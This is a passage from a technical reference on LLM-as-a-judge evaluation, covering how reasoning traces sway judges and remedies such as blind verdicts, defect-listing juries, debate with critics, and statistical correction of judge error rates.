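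### Recording a blind verdict first

A blind verdict is one that the judge gives before it sees the trace. A procedure built on it could run as follows:

1. Give the judge only the question and the answer. Ask for a verdict and save it.
2. In a new prompt, show the judge the trace and its blind verdict.
3. Let the judge change the verdict only if it quotes a passage from the trace and names a fact or calculation that bears on the answer. For the Toyota answer, the trace's remark about a first import in 1957 would qualify. Praise for thorough reasoning would not.
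4. Check the stated reason separately, by looking up the fact, redoing the calculation or asking a judge that hasn't seen the trace.
5. If the reason fails the check, or nobody can check it, keep the blind verdict.

This procedure is an inference from the findings. Tu and colleagues collected verdicts with and without the trace separately, and they did not require any judge to justify changing a verdict. The check works even if the stated reason isn't the judge's real one.

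A cruder rule, which requires no reasons, passes an answer only if the judge accepts it both with and without the trace. The trace can then turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. The table uses published figures to estimate how this rule would have performed on Natural Questions. It gives the likelihood ratio of an acceptance, with ranges where the number of correct answers rejected both times is uncertain.

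| Judge | Answering model | Blind verdict | With the trace | Accepted both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 7.4 | 6.9 to 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.5 | 1.1 | at least 5 |

The rule would have protected GPT-4o almost completely, because a persuasive trace can't get an answer accepted once the judge has rejected it. Qwen3-8B would have done slightly better than with either verdict alone. That gain may not come from the trace, since the judges' output was partly random and a second blind verdict might have helped as much.

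However, the rule also can't prevent a correct answer from being rejected. Claude would have rejected 44% to 53% of the correct answers, compared with 9% when it judged blind.

### Separating the answer from the reasoning

A judge can also give separate verdicts on the answer and the reasoning. Zhang and Wu tested this with a judge that had source documents. In 26 of 43 cases where the judge had rejected a correct answer that came with a corrupted rationale, it supported the answer once it could fault the rationale separately. A judge without documents has less evidence to assess the answer with, so it is safer to ask for that verdict in a prompt that doesn't contain the trace.

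The verdict on the reasoning can be broken down further, into the trace's factual claims:

1. List the claims, leaving out those that restate the question and those that the model later withdrew.
2. Put each claim in a prompt of its own, without the rest of the trace, and check it against a source if there is one.
3. Note which claims the answer depends on.
4. Count false claims against the answer, with a weight based on how often they accompany wrong answers in a labeled sample.

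Gekhman and colleagues tested extracting and checking claims on factual questions but did not pass the results to a judge. Mittal and Arike's results for single steps of maths solutions support checking claims one at a time. Step 3 is probably the weakest, because the models Du and colleagues tested were poor at identifying which steps had influenced an answer.

A trace whose claims all pass should raise confidence only a little, since true claims can fit a wrong answer just as well.

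### A jury that lists defects

*Reasoning Jury*, a study by researchers at Amazon, has several models look for defects in a trace. Each juror reads the problem, the trace and the final answer, then lists the defects it finds before seeing the other jurors' findings. For each defect, it must name the step, explain what is wrong, rate the severity and quote the trace. The jurors see the trace from the start, so their verdicts aren't blind in the sense used above.

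The system then combines the lists in one of two ways. In consolidation, a model reads the trace again along with all the lists and writes a merged list. In deliberation, a moderator calls on the jurors in turn to defend, dispute or withdraw particular defects, until they agree or run out of new arguments. The moderator sees the discussion but not the problem or the trace, which is meant to stop it from acting as an extra juror. The researchers didn't test whether this restriction makes a difference.

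Their main test used 200 solutions to advanced competition maths problems in which people had marked the faulty steps. The score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps a judge flags and the share of sound steps it doesn't flag.

| Judge | Balanced F1 | Cost of judging 200 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | $79.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 | not reported |
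| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | not reported |
| Jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, consolidation | 80.3 | $6.50 |
| Jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, deliberation | 82.3 | $12.35 |

The jury scored higher than three of the four single commercial judges but lower than GPT-5.4. It cost 8% to 16% as much as Opus 4.6, the only commercial judge whose cost the researchers compared. The saving came entirely from the low price of gpt-oss-120b, because the jury used 3.4 to 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus. Another jury, which combined GPT-5.4 with four other models, scored 84.4, but its gain over GPT-5.4 alone was well within the margin of error.

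Most of the benefit came from pooling what the jurors had found separately. Combining all their lists did better than deliberation in two of six panels and worse in four. Majority voting scored 9 to 26 points below the jury's consensus because jurors seldom flagged exactly the same step.

In the same study, four open models served as the jury for 1,920 solutions by Nemotron 3 Super to problems from the 2026 AIME, an American maths competition. They reported at least one significant defect in 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers and in 505 of the 1,536 with correct ones. A judge that accepted only solutions without such a defect would accept 67% of the correct answers and 3% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 21. But 58% of the answers it rejected would be correct.

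The ratio is impressive, but the study doesn't report how well the same jurors judged the answers without the traces, which matters because strong models can often solve these problems themselves. The result also doesn't carry over easily to factual questions, where a juror may have no way to detect a false premise.

Specific objections also helped when Nemotron 3 Super retried the problems whose solutions the jury had flagged. It got 76.2% of them right when the feedback described what was wrong and how serious it was, and 71.2% when the feedback identified only which steps were faulty.

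### Showing the judge a rival answer

A trace usually makes a case for one answer, so another remedy is to show the judge a case for a different one:

1. Ask another model for the most plausible different answer and the reasoning for it.
2. Show the judge both answers with their reasoning, at similar length and without saying which one is under review.
3. Let the judge choose either answer or neither.
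4. Repeat with the order reversed, and treat a changed choice as no verdict.

This version adapts an older idea called debate, in which models argue before a judge that is less capable than they are. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the passage a question was about, since the debaters could quote from it. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains in maths, coding and logic, where they gave weak judges the whole problem.

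Later studies disagree about how much debate protects a judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single adviser on claims about Covid and the climate. A correct adviser helped the judges more than debate did, but a wrong adviser greatly lowered their accuracy. Debate gave steadier results, especially for Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker of the two judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when defending their own beliefs, which should favor the truth when those beliefs are correct. However, the models sometimes made more elaborate and higher-quality arguments when arguing against their beliefs. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) found that a persuasive false answer could convince a judge even when the judge was also shown a factual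 one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. A strong model answered coding problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its answer to a weaker judge. In the debate condition, a critic also read the answer and told the judge whether it agreed and why. The critic did not have to attack an answer it thought correct. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers.

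| Task | Answering model and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings with large gains, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points and the false rejection rate hardly changed. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less on its own once it had the critic's response, treating the critic's disagreement itself as evidence.

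Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these conditions from general ability with five pairings. They also found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique seems to be enough.

A judge can check a critic's claim about code by working through an example, but to check a claim about when Toyota's first car reached California, it has to know the date or have a source. On factual questions without documents, a weak judge may therefore have to weigh claims from both sides that it can't verify, and the critic didn't help in this setting.

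### Estimating accuracy from an imperfect judge

People who test a model may need only its overall accuracy, not the right verdict on every answer. They can estimate that even from a judge that makes many mistakes, as long as they know how often it makes them. Let t be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and θ the share of answers that are correct. Then

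pass rate = tθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (pass rate − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. People label a calibration sample of answers as correct or wrong, the judge assesses the same answers, and comparing the two sets of judgments gives t and f.

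The next table applies the correction to Qwen3-8B's verdicts on its own answers to Natural Questions, using the acceptance rates found earlier. The standard errors, which measure the typical size of the random error in an estimate, are this reference's own arithmetic. When t and f are known exactly, the standard error for n answers with pass rate p is

√(p(1 − p) / n) / (t − f)

| 500 answers, 23.2% of them correct | Without the trace | With the trace |
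|---|---|---|
| t | 0.845 | 0.957 |
| f | 0.497 | 0.857 |
| Pass rate | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| Corrected estimate of accuracy | 23% | 23% |
| Standard error if t and f are known | 6 points | 15 points |
| Standard error if t and f come from 200 labeled answers | 11 points | 27 points |

Both corrected estimates are right because t and f came from the same answers. But dividing by t − f multiplies the random error in the pass rate by about 3 without the trace and by 10 with it. Even if t and f were known, a 95% confidence interval with the trace would run from 0% to about 50%. The 500 verdicts with the trace are about as informative as labels for 8 randomly chosen answers, and the verdicts without it are about as informative as 44 labels.

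The last row uses the formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues that includes the error in t and f. Its result suggests that using the judge saves little or no work, since the 200 labels alone would give the model's accuracy with a standard error of only 3 points. With a judge this poor, it is better to estimate accuracy directly from the labels and use the judge's verdicts only for a slight adjustment, if at all.

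*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) similarly combines labels and verdicts. Its constrained-likelihood method finds the values of θ, t and f that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable, while keeping t and f within limits set by the labeled answers. For example, if people had labeled 46 answers as correct and the judge had accepted 39 of them, t would have to lie between about 77% and 89%. These limits are 75% credible intervals, which narrow as the number of labels grows.

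The limits prevent implausible estimates when labels are scarce. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods, roughly the effect of labeling 10% more answers. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence and fitted each group separately lowered the error by up to about 30%. The estimate will be biased if the true t or f lies outside its limits. Shen and colleagues also assume that the labeled and unlabeled answers come from the same model.

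### Why calibration fails when the answering model changes

The correction would save the most work if people could measure t and f once and reuse them for every later model. Reusing them is valid only if the judge's verdict depends on whether an answer is correct and not on which model wrote it. Traces make this assumption much less plausible, because some models' traces are far more persuasive than others'.

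GPT-4o's verdicts on Natural Questions show how large the error can be. If a developer measured t and f on Qwen3-8B's answers and reused them for DeepSeek-V3.1, which was right 46.4% of the time, the corrected estimate of DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy would be about 38% without the traces and about 115% with them. The estimate with traces is so high because GPT-4o accepted 29% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers but 87% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. An estimate above 100% is obviously wrong, but slightly less persuasive traces might have produced a believable one, such as 80%.

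*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar failure when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges were much worse at telling Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. For one judge, Mistral Large, t − f was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same t and f put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

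Measuring t and f separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was more than 100 points wide. A method that starts from the labeled accuracy and gives little weight to a poor judge correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

A shared correction can mislead even when t − f looks similar for both models. On maths questions, the difference in t − f was small enough to be chance, yet the correction still gave one of two almost equally accurate models a clear lead. Fiedler recommends reporting t, f and t − f with confidence intervals for each model, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor. A developer who shows traces to the judge should also label new answers whenever the answering model's reasoning style changes.

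### Choosing a procedure

GPT-4o's results show that whether a judge counts as weak or strong depends on which model's traces it reads. The practical test is to label a sample of the answering model's answers and compare the judge's t and f with and without the traces.

If the traces make the judge worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, it should give its verdict without them. It can still use them under the one-way rule if wrongly accepting an answer would be much worse than wrongly rejecting one. Rival arguments are a poor choice for a weak judge that can't check them. When the aim is to measure overall accuracy, a few dozen human labels may be more useful than hundreds of the judge's verdicts.

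A judge that isn't easily misled by reasoning traces can record a verdict before seeing them, then read them and change the verdict only for a reason that proves correct when checked. A single critique from a model that is better than the judge at spotting errors may also help, particularly in maths and code, where the judge can verify the objection. A jury is worth trying when the best single judge is too expensive or unavailable.

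A judge with documents should look for the answer in them before it reads the trace. It should then give separate verdicts on the answer and the reasoning, and quote the passage that supports each verdict. If the documents don't settle the question, it is worth checking individual claims from the trace and from any critic against them.
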